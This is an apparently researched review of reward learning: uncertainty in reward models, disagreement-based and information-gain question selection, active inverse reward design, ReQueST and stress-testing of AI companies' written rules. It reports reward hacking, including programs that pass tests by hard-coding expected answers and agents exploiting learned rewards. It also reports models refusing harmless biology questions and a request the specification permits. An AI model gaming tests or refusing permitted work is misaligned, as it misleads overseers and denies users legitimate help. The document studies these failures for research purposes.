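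RewardBench was new to these models, but its answers weren't selected because the models overrate them. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the calibration would hold during training that rewards such answers. The lists and long summaries suggest that it often wouldn't. Setting examples aside to check or adjust the uncertainty, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does with 20% of its training data, has a similar limitation, because the check is most informative about answers that resemble those examples.

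Even when the uncertainty estimates are accurate, caution at one stage of training can cause problems at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a model closer to its starting point while it learned from fixed data made reward hacking worse in later reinforcement learning, contrary to the common assumption that this would make the model behave more safely.

### Training models to disagree

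Ordinary ensembles disagree by accident. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make models disagree on purpose. In their running example, every labelled photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so "cow or camel" and "grass or sand" fit the labels equally well. The method has four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled photographs from the conditions where the system will be used, including some cows on sand and camels on grass.
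2. Build a network with shared early layers and two or more *heads*, which are final layers that each make their own prediction.
3. Train every head to get the labelled photographs right, while making the heads' predictions on the unlabelled ones as independent of each other as possible.
4. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

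The training in step 3 minimizes

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(f_i)$$

*L*_fit counts errors on the labelled photographs. *I* is the *mutual information* between two heads on the unlabelled ones, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. It is zero when the predictions are independent, as they are for an animal head and a background head if the four combinations of animal and background are equally common. These two heads agree half the time. Rewarding disagreement instead wouldn't work, because a head could use the same background as another head and give the opposite answer. *L*_balance stops a head from labelling every photograph a cow.

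Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which every labelled waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Their method got 82.4% right, while the better of two independently trained models, chosen with the same labelling step, got only 36.0%. Apparently neither of those two models had learned to classify by the bird, so choosing between them couldn't help much. With four extra labels, the new method also beat two alternatives that used 128.

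The method doesn't always outperform its competitors. On a standard set of celebrity photographs with a weaker false pattern, its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 55.0%. The best competing method reached 81.1% when developers had group labels to tune it with, but only 40.6% without them. All these tests used image and text classifiers, not reward models.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, examined when the approach fails and found that its accuracy depends on the share of disambiguating cases in the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when about half the unlabelled examples were disambiguating. A related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains each new model to contradict the previous one wherever it can, worked best when all of them were. At other proportions, accuracy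 fell by as much as 30 points, and as the share approached zero, both methods did no better than guessing. A developer whose disambiguating cases make up one example in a thousand would therefore have to gather many more of them before using either method.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best network design and pretraining could lower performance by up to 20 points, and that training more than two heads didn't meaningfully improve it. The selection step can't make up for a poor set of heads, because labels can only help select a rule that at least one head has learned.

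### When people have no settled answer

Whether an animal in the desert is a cow has a definite answer, so one label settles the question. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Occam's razor argument, has worked on this kind of question and on a harder kind. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first kind with a method close to Lee and colleagues', for training data that leave the right rule completely open. Armstrong's essay *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* addresses the harder kind, where people's present values give no definite answer, or give different answers depending on how the question is worded. *Value extrapolation* means extending a person's values to such situations in a way they would endorse.

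The essay argues that people can't safely rely on an AI system until it does this well, and it criticizes two apparent shortcuts. One is to have the system act only in ways that typical people would call normal and good. But a very capable system could make an ordinary-looking explanatory video whose colours happened to hypnotize one viewer, and no reviewer would object.

The other shortcut is to ask people what they want and, if the wording affects the answer, how they would like to be asked. Armstrong replies that asking well already requires knowing a lot about what people value. It is pointless for a robot to ask "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" unless, say, a cat is trapped between it and the wall. The system must also interpret the answer, which requires assumptions about how people's words relate to their values.

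A commenter objected that a well-meaning person can help someone else without knowing their extrapolated values, and could even help an alien by acting cautiously while learning how it thinks. Armstrong doubted this would work if the alien were strange enough, because the helper would read human assumptions into everything the alien did.

The essay seems too pessimistic about whether a system can tell when to ask. A system could treat disagreement among its reward models as a reason to ask. It would then stop for the cat as long as one model gave the cat's safety enough weight, even if it didn't know in advance which model was right. But if the person's answer depends on how the question is worded, different wordings could produce labels that select rival models, and the models' disagreement can't show which wording to trust.

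## Which question should the system ask next?

Reward models can disagree about far more cases than anyone has time to label, so a system that asks when they disagree still has to choose its questions. Asking wherever the answer is hardest to predict can waste questions. If two programs are equally good, the person picks one at random, and the system learns nothing about what they want, however uncertain it was about their choice.

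*Information gain* avoids this problem by measuring the expected reduction in uncertainty about intent. Let *H* stand for uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit, and a choice that goes one way 90% of the time has 0.47. There are two ways to split the total uncertainty about the intent *h* and the answer *a*:

$$H(h,a) = H(h) + H(a \mid h) = H(a) + H(h \mid a)$$

Rearranging gives

$$H(h) - H(h \mid a) = H(a) - H(a \mid h)$$

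The left side is the information gain, which is the uncertainty about intent before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. The right side is usually easier to compute. It is the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the rater's own unpredictability, which is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the system already knew the intent.

In the programs example, the system starts at 50/50 between "they want programs that work" and "they want programs that pass the tests", and the rater is 90% reliable:

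| Programs to compare | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if intent were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good programs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One works and passes, the other does neither | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| One has the test answers typed in, the other works but fails a faulty test | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

A rule based only on uncertainty about the answer would rate the first and last comparisons equally, and could select only questions that the person would answer at random.

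Asking about a second disambiguating pair would gain only 0.21 bits, because the system would already be 90% sure of the answer to the underlying question. With a rater who is right 60% of the time, even the first such pair would gain only 0.03 bits. If one pair in a thousand disambiguates, asking the reliable rater about a random pair gains about 0.0005 bits on average, so asking about the first disambiguating pair gains about as much information as asking a thousand random questions.

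Systems that use an ensemble of models often replace information gain with a simpler disagreement score. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compares the two. If a fraction *p* of the models predict that the person will prefer the first option, the disagreement score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the models split evenly. This score ignores how confident each model is. It is the same for two models that give the first option a 51% and a 49% chance of being preferred as for two that give it 99% and 1%, but the information gain is 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.92 bits for the second.

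In theory, well-chosen questions can greatly reduce the amount of labelling needed. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) considers a system that explores an environment without any reward, then asks a person whether particular actions were good or bad. It always asks about the action on which two still-plausible models of the person's answers differ most. The number of questions it needs depends on the length of the task and the complexity of those models, but not on how close to optimal the final policy has to be. This is possible because the answers are binary. If the person is right at least 80% of the time, a rough estimate of how often they would say "good" is enough to tell whether it is above 50%.

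The proof assumes that the true model of the person's answers is among the candidates. It also defines a good action as one that the person calls good more than half the time, so in this theory the person can't be systematically wrong about rare cases.

### What the best choice hides

Inverse reward design learns from the reward a designer settles on, which shows the behaviour they like best in the training environment. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues add questions about options the designer would never have picked.

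Their example is a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a reward that counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty of 5 for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights. Suppose the flights on offer were these:

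| Flight | True cost to Alice | Cost under the reward she wrote |
|---|---|---|
| $6, one stop, overnight | 14 | 11 |
| $7, nonstop, overnight | 10 | 7 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | 13 | 13 |

The $7 flight is still the best choice for any overnight penalty below $6, so Alice's satisfaction with it is no evidence that she wouldn't pay $3 to avoid flying at night. If a later search offers a cheap overnight flight and a slightly more expensive daytime one, the program will buy the overnight one.

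To find out more, the system offers Alice two rewards that deliberately ignore stops. One counts only the price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also has an overnight penalty of 3 and leads to the $8 flight. Alice would never book either, but she prefers the $8 one, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. If the comparison had included the best option, she would have chosen it, and the system would not have learned this.

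The system could learn more from such comparisons than from a single choice of the best reward. If a designer who never errs picks the best of ten rewards, there are ten possible answers. If she compares them in pairs, the system can eventually learn their full ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible rankings.

Choosing the most informative set of rewards to offer is expensive. There are about 75 million ways to pick five rewards from a pool of 100, so the researchers build the set greedily:

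1. Work out in advance how the system would behave under each reward in the pool.
2. Start the set with one reward chosen at random.
3. Try adding each of the others in turn, calculate the information gain of the resulting question, and keep the best addition.
4. Repeat until the set is large enough, ask the designer to choose from it, and update the posterior using inverse reward design.

This takes a few hundred calculations per question and worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. In another version, the system fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set one or a few, as if moving a slider.

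The experiments used simulated designers in two settings: choosing among flights described by 20 features, and moving through a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After 20 questions, actively chosen sets led to much less regret in new environments than random sets did. The advantage grew with more questions, probably because a random question rarely addresses the little uncertainty that remains. Offering every reward at once, as ordinary inverse reward design does, worked better for the first question, but small sets did better after as few as five questions.

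One result shows that measuring progress in bits can be misleading. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the system assumed a simple weighted sum, its uncertainty became low while its regret stayed high. Information gain measures only how far the system has narrowed down the hypotheses it considers, so a system can gain a lot of information and become confident in a wrong answer. The method also can't ask about lava if the training environment has none, because that would require inventing new cases.

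### Starting from the right uncertainty

Information gain also depends on the probabilities the system starts with. A robot that mistook a person's inattention during demonstrations for indifference will use its first few questions to correct that mistake.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the starting point before asking anything. Their earlier method for detecting underspecified features sorts the features into three blocks, and the robot treats each block differently:

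| Features | Starting belief about their weights |
|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Keep what the demonstrations suggested |
| Relevant but underspecified | Discard what the demonstrations suggested and treat all weights as equally plausible |
| Probably irrelevant | Assume a weight near zero, more firmly the less relevant a language model considers the feature |

The robot then shows pairs of movements to the person and asks which they prefer, choosing each pair for its information gain. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the middle block of features, so the pairs tend to differ in those features without the robot being told to focus on them.

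In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the corrected starting point improved the learned reward's score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with choosing questions by information gain from the uncorrected starting point. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Aiming questions at the neglected features without correcting the starting point was less effective, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading evidence, not just from asking about those features.

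Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task about a simulated robot carrying coffee. Correcting the starting point significantly improved the learned reward, as did explaining which feature to focus on, and doing both improved it by more than the sum of the separate effects. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't significantly prefer getting explanations, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves. The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the results show how much good questions can help once the system has correctly identified what it neglected.

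In the simulations, the robot sometimes made a wrong diagnosis, flagging a feature that people had demonstrated well and discarding good evidence about it. It then did worse than a robot with the correct list until the answers to its questions had replaced that evidence.

Focusing people's attention too narrowly can also backfire. When only one feature was underspecified, robots that told people to concentrate on it improved for the first few questions and then got worse. Each answer showed, for example, that the person cared about the distance to other people, but not how much compared with keeping the cup upright. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as the weight on that one feature grew, the others shrank. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot resolves each feature, but they haven't tested when to do so.

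### Questions that change a decision

Some uncertainty makes no difference to anything the system will do. The *value of information* of a question is the expected improvement in the system's decision from hearing the answer:

$$\text{value}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x) \mid a]\Big] - \max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x)]$$

Here *x* is an action and *r* its reward. The first term is the expected reward if the system receives the answer *a* before choosing an action, and the second is the expected reward if it chooses now.

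Suppose a coding assistant can ask one of two questions, and the person answers correctly 90% of the time:

| Question | Current belief | What is at stake | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer short comments or long ones? | 50/50 | 1 point for the right style | 0.53 bits | 0.4 points |
| Do you mind if I delete the old logs? | 95% sure they don't | +10 if they don't mind, −100 if they do | 0.12 bits | 3.55 points |

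If the assistant doesn't ask about the logs, it will delete them, with an expected reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If it asks, it deletes them only when told to go ahead. There is an 85.5% chance that the person doesn't mind and says so, and a 0.5% chance that they do mind but answer wrongly, so the expected reward is 8.55 − 0.5 = 8.05. The second question yields less than a quarter as much information as the first but raises the expected reward by about nine times as much.

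If the assistant had no way to delete files, the answer about the logs would contain just as many bits and be worth nothing.

The value of information has its own weakness, because it can be zero for each question alone but positive for several together. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the person likes short comments. One contrary answer would reduce them to 11 to 1, which isn't enough to change the assistant's choice, so the question has no value by this measure. Three contrary answers in a row would change it. An assistant that evaluates questions one at a time could therefore stop asking too early.

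Calculating the value also requires knowing which decisions lie ahead. Nobody can list in advance the searches that Alice's flight program will face, so reducing uncertainty in general is a reasonable substitute. That may be why information gain is more common in practice, even though it treats comment length and file loss as equally important.

### Whom to ask, and how

Most systems collect answers from many people, some more reliable than others. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that a system can often learn more by asking a less reliable person, for the same reason that noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones.

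Suppose restaurant A is better than restaurant B, and the system assigns equal probability to a reward difference of 0.5 and a difference of 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 10, a person would pick A more than 99% of the time in either case, so their answer would give the system only about 0.003 bits of information about the difference. With β = 1, they would pick A 62% of the time if the difference were 0.5 and 88% if it were 2. This less reliable person's answer would give the system about 0.067 bits, about 20 times as much.

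The reliable person is still the better choice when the system doesn't know which restaurant is better. In a simulation by Barnett and colleagues, a system chose which of 21 teachers, with β between 0 and 4, would compare restaurants by their cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. It picked whichever teacher would make its beliefs most accurate on average. At first it mostly chose reliable teachers, whose answers settled the direction of each preference. Later it moved to less reliable ones, whose mistakes showed how strong each preference was. This worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher or choosing one at random.

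The result comes from an idealized setting in which the system was given every teacher's β and the teachers' mistakes followed the formula exactly. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real people also make systematic errors, and a system that treated those errors as signs of a weak preference would draw the wrong conclusion.

A system can also choose the form of the feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a robot that knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking vases. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then decides whether to request approval, a correction, a ranking, a demonstration or just a record of where the person looks. It favors forms that have been informative, take little effort and are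 likely to be provided, with a bonus for forms it has rarely tried.

In four simulated settings, this method caused about as little harm as the best alternative, or less. Corrections worked well alone but required someone to watch the robot constantly. The robot did better at pushing a box when demonstrations came before corrections, but in the vase world it did better when demonstrations came after. A designer would struggle to guess the better order in advance, which is a good reason to let the system adapt. However, the simulated people always answered accurately, and the robot was given the amount of effort each form of feedback would require from them.

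### Does it work for language models?

The evidence from larger systems has been mixed from the start. When Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing and robotic agents in 2017, they used three reward models to screen ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, then showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They called disagreement a crude approximation and said the ideal criterion would be the value of information, which they left to future work.

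The timing of the questions mattered more consistently than the choice of questions. A reward model trained only on comparisons collected at the start never learned about situations the agent reached later. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played very long rallies. Tests of different methods for choosing questions therefore need to keep the timing the same.

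*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain so far for a language model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its method matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. For each prompt, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 replies. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which reply in each pair a person would choose, and the system asks about the pair whose predictions vary most. When a prompt asked whether a passage was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.".

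Not all of this tenfold gain comes from choosing better questions. The conventional version collected all its labels on responses from the original model, while the new one updated the model after every 64 labels. The fair comparison is with a third version, which also learned continuously but picked its pairs at random. It did much better than conventional RLHF, though not as well as the version that chose its pairs. The projection that the gain will reach 1,000-fold with a million labels is extrapolated from far smaller runs. A large reward model also supplied both the labels and the final evaluation, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chatbot had learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

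*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) more cleanly isolates the effect of choosing questions. Each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best of 20 replies to a prompt. The system requests a label only when the votes are widely split, and lets the ensemble label the other prompts. It also skips pairs to which the individual models give near-even odds, which serves the same purpose as the subtracted term in information gain.

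As a control, the researchers sent the same share of prompts to the labeller at random and left everything else unchanged. Across three runs, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than choosing at random at every number of labels. With a Qwen model and 31,500 labels, the system scored 15.3% on a separate benchmark, compared with 12.9% for a standard method with 64,000 labels. With a small Llama model, the leading methods' benchmark scores were too close to separate, but the system used less than half as many labels as the standard method. Skipping the ambiguous pairs made only a small difference, perhaps because the labeller was a reward model that never gave a random answer.

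In contrast, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and found that choosing questions actively did not consistently improve win rate over choosing them at random. Active selection also made each round of training take about 20 times as long. The main exception was a Gemma model trained to be harmless. With random questions, its accuracy on general benchmarks collapsed in some runs, and active selection prevented this.

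They suggest that language models already have strong priors and need little steering, so almost any pair of a model's own replies is informative enough. This could be part of the explanation, but the other two trials also used pretrained models and fresh replies.

A more likely reason is what their method measured. It picked prompts for which the chatbot's replies were least predictable, then picked the pairs of replies whose implied rewards were furthest apart. A request for a poem has many possible replies even if the system knows exactly what the person likes, so the first step measures uncertainty about wording rather than intent. The second step favours pairs in which the model already rates one reply much higher than the other. Both successful methods used their ensembles to find questions for which plausible hypotheses about intent predict different answers, and neither step does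 this. Oh and colleagues tested only one way of choosing questions, as they acknowledge, so their result is better evidence against that method than against active selection in general.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the usual criteria for choosing questions, borrowed from the general theory of experimental design, don't suit comparisons. On real preference datasets, their methods learned more than existing ones from the same number of labels.

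Whether extra computation to save labels is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human time, so heavy computation that saved a few labels would have brought little benefit. It would be more worthwhile if each label required an hour of an expert's time.

All of these language-model trials measured average performance on ordinary prompts, so they provide little evidence about rare disambiguating cases. Sixteen replies to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. If one pair in a thousand were disambiguating, and pairs were independent, there would be only an 11% chance that a selection rule had even one disambiguating pair to choose.

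Choosing questions by how much the reward models disagree could make some mistakes harder to find. If every model in the ensemble overrates replies with lists, they will all rate the same reply highest, and Singhal and colleagues' system will train the chatbot on the ensemble's own label without asking anyone. Developers therefore have good reason to keep asking some questions at random, because these would occasionally reach a person who could correct the mistake.

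## How can disambiguating cases be found or created?

If none of the available cases separates the hypotheses about intent, a rule for choosing questions doesn't help. A developer can then search more existing cases for a disambiguating one (*selection*) or create one (*construction*).

Selecting disambiguating cases saves labels but still requires a search. If a fraction α = 1/1,000 of program pairs separates "the person wants programs that work" from "the person wants programs that pass the tests", a system has to inspect about 1/α = 1,000 pairs to find one for the person to label. Constructing a case can avoid this search. A programmer who has thought of both hypotheses can, within minutes, write a program that passes the tests by returning the expected answers but fails on other inputs. Construction can also work when α is zero. If the cheese and the water are in the same corner of every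 existing maze, a psychologist can build a maze with them in different corners.

### What selection can save

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that when every label is correct, choosing which examples to label can save anywhere from no labels to an enormous number of them.

Suppose a person likes replies up to a certain length and dislikes longer ones, and the system has 1,000 replies of different lengths. It can ask about the reply of middle length, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat. Ten labels are enough to find the cut-off. For a cut-off like this, getting the error rate below ε takes about 1/ε labels if the replies are picked at random, but only about log(1/ε) if the system chooses which ones to ask about.

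Now suppose the person is happy with replies on every topic but one, and there are 1,000 equally common topics. An acceptable reply on one topic rules out only that topic, so the system has to ask about roughly 500 topics for an even chance of finding the exception. Dasgupta proved that no way of selecting questions avoids this, however many unlabelled replies the system can look through.

The general result uses two numbers. A good question eliminates at least a fraction ρ of the pairs of hypotheses that still need separating, whatever the answer, and τ is the fraction of cases that are this good. Roughly,

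$$\text{labels needed} \propto \frac{1}{\rho}, \qquad \text{unlabelled cases needed} \propto \frac{1}{\tau}$$

A small τ causes the same trouble as a small α. Dasgupta gives an example in which most cases barely help, but a very small fraction split the hypotheses in half. In the topics example, these rare cases might be digests that each cover 500 topics. If the person rejects any digest that includes the problem topic, about ten well-chosen digests would identify it. But if only one reply in a million is a digest, the system has to look through about a million replies to find each one.

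A system that can write its own digests avoids that search. Learning theorists call a question about any case the system chooses a *membership query*. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) showed that even these queries have limits. If every possible case concerns only one topic, the system may still need to ask 999 of them.

Angluin's analysis also offers a solution, which is to ask for a counterexample: "Is everything you object to on this list? If not, name something that isn't." One answer could reveal the topic. But the person has to think of the objection unprompted, and Alice never thought of lava.

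Constructing a realistic case can be hard too. Angluin mentions a system that learns to recognise tumours. It may identify which features to ask about, but be unable to produce an X-ray that shows them.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that constructs its own questions. Its example is a runaway train that a driver can leave on its track or divert to another. One hypothesis is that the person wants as few people hurt as possible, and the other is that they object to actively diverting the train into anyone. The hypotheses disagree only if more people are on the current track and some are on the other. That hardly ever happens, but the system can construct the case and ask about it.

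Their method, called ReQueST, works like this:

1. Record what happens when an agent acts at random in the training environment, and train a *world model* on the recordings. It predicts which situations are likely at the start and what each action leads to, so it can estimate how plausible any imagined sequence of events is.
2. Train several networks to classify each moment of behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral. Each class has a fixed reward, and the average prediction gives the reward model.
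3. Construct four imagined clips, one for each criterion in the table below.
4. Ask a person to label every moment in the clips, retrain the networks, and repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
5. Use the world model and the learned reward to plan the agent's actions in the real environment.

| What the clip maximizes | Purpose | Typical clip in a driving game |
|---|---|---|
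| Disagreement among the networks | Get labels that are likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Catch bad behaviour that the model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
| Predicted reward, with the sign reversed | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Difference from clips already labelled | Cover behaviour that nobody has judged | The car stays still |

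The four criteria are substitutes for the value of information, which takes more computation because it requires working out how an agent would behave after every possible answer. The second criterion can catch even a mistake that all the networks share, because a person who sees the behaviour the model scores highest may notice what is wrong with it.

Left to itself, this search could produce clips that make no sense. Each clip ξ therefore maximizes a sum of two terms:

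$$J(\xi) + \lambda \log p(\xi)$$

*J* is the criterion, *p* is the plausibility of the clip according to the world model, and λ sets how much realism matters.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in three settings, using programs with access to the true reward in place of people. In one, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Methods that used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap.

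The map also shows how the second criterion catches errors. The demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, so the reward model at first predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first clips that maximized predicted reward were therefore in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent could act on it.

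In another test, the training environment contained only handwritten digits from 5 to 9, and the test environment only digits from 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than asking about the training digits, because it could generate the missing ones. It also did better in the driving game. Clips built to meet the criteria were more useful than random samples from the world model, especially in driving, so it matters which clips the method generates, as well as that it can generate new ones.

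The best amount of realism varied by task. On the map, the system had to ignore realism entirely to ask about the trap. For digits, an intermediate λ worked best. In the driving game, it was best to use clips that followed the world model exactly, because less constrained ones were often incomprehensible.

These results depend on what the researchers put into the world models. They wrote the map's world model by hand and trained the digit model on all ten digits, including those missing from the training environment. A system whose world model contains no lava can't ask about lava. With the digits and the map, ReQueST did no better than simpler methods when the test conditions matched the training conditions, and sometimes did worse, because it asked about situations that never came up. In the driving game the conditions always matched, and ReQueST's advantage came mostly from asking about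 more varied and more dangerous driving than the simpler methods produced.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) repeated the method with real people in a 3D world where an agent collects objects. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents than conventional reinforcement learning. Constructing cases also reduced the need to search for them, but most of the human effort went into building a good enough world model. People spent 160 hours exploring safely to provide data for the model, and only 10 hours judging behaviour.

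### Stress-testing written rules

Developers who work with text can skip most of that effort, because language models can describe a wide range of situations. Zhang and colleagues used language models to look for cases that AI companies' written rules for their models don't settle.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The models also wrote two variants of each request, in which the user clearly favours one of the values. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to draw different behaviour from models.

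Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Asking a model to score the answers directly gave unreliable numbers, so Claude 4 Opus first described seven possible responses to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each real answer to one of these. If *r*ᵢᵛ is model *i*'s score on value *v*, the disagreement is the larger of two standard deviations:

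$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\left(r_1^{v}, \ldots, r_{12}^{v}\right)$$

A *D* of 1.5 or more means at least two models are three or more points apart, such as one that strongly favours a value and one that is neutral. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

To check whether disagreement points to faulty rules, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

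| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. When five models respond in very different ways, at least one should follow the rules if they permit any good answer. If all five fail, the rules may contradict each other. For example, if a request could be dangerous or could be legitimate research, refusing it breaks the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it breaks a safety rule. All five models failed about five times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed as in random scenarios. They all failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

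These ratios count only cases where all five models failed, so they don't mean violations in general were 13 times as frequent. They also depend on the judges, who agreed only about 70% of the time. If one judge's objection had been enough for an answer to fail, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%. In one case, a judge passed a home-school science course on the grounds that nothing in it was false, while another failed it for leaving out evolution. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat such splits as further evidence of unclear wording.

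A search for disagreement will miss any problem that all the models handle in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though the specification's rules conflict on this request. It has a rule about factual accuracy, but it also tells models to present views from anywhere on the opinion spectrum, and it includes a similar example about tobacco in which the model should help.

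Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the rules. Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mostly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus. Other disagreements are due to chance. *DRIP-R* (2026) gave four models ambiguous shop policies and ran each model three times on 98 scenarios. For three of the four, running the same model again was almost as unpredictable as asking a different one. GPT-5's decisions matched across runs only 34.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' measure uses one score per model, so it can't distinguish a stable difference between models from one that would vanish on a second run.

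Model quality matters as well, because a developer who used weak models to search for unclear rules would mostly find the models' own mistakes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had models from three companies label real conversations using one detailed set of rules. A manual check of some of the 191 remaining disagreements among the strongest models found that most were ambiguous. Each model could cite a rule for its decision, such as a ban on slurs or an exception for education. But in 93% of the cases where the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, Nano had flagged something as harmful that Opus had not, often because it reacted to keywords and ignored the exceptions.

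*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a loop called RuleForge, in which one component searches for scenarios that remain ambiguous under the current rules and another revises the rules to reduce that ambiguity. Both of the revised rule sets gained rules about which other rules take priority. The order of priority could be clear but still wrong, so people would have to judge the scenarios that led to it.

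### Cases that mean nothing to people

Many constructed cases fail when people are asked about them. In *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang trained neural networks with a method like the search for the right reply length. It takes one example from inside a category and one from outside, and asks about the point halfway between them. The answer shows which half contains the boundary, so each question halves the range where it could be. When a program supplied the answers, the method learned functions with 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. Standard training on the same functions had stalled at about 90% after 150 hours.

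Baum and Lang then tried their method with people and handwritten digits. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes what went wrong. A typical question showed a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered very inconsistently. The method kept asking about the boundary because a correct answer there would be the most informative, but people are least consistent at the boundaries of a concept. The method also took every answer as correct, whereas a system that estimated information gain properly would subtract this unpredictability and ask something else.

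Greater realism, as in ReQueST, can help with random-looking blurs, but it can't fix every ambiguous image, since real handwriting also includes digits that could be a 5 or a 7.

Angluin and colleagues suggest letting people answer "I don't know". They proved that for some kinds of concept, a learner needs far more questions if people give wrong answers than if they admit to not knowing. Asking again doesn't help in their model, because the same question always gets the same answer. They also don't require the system to classify the cases that people couldn't, because if nobody can say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, either label will do. That makes sense for blurs but not for the runaway train, where the system has to act even if the person can't say how.

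### Questions people haven't settled

Even a clear scenario can have no answer for the system to discover. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels come from people who had no preference but answered anyway.

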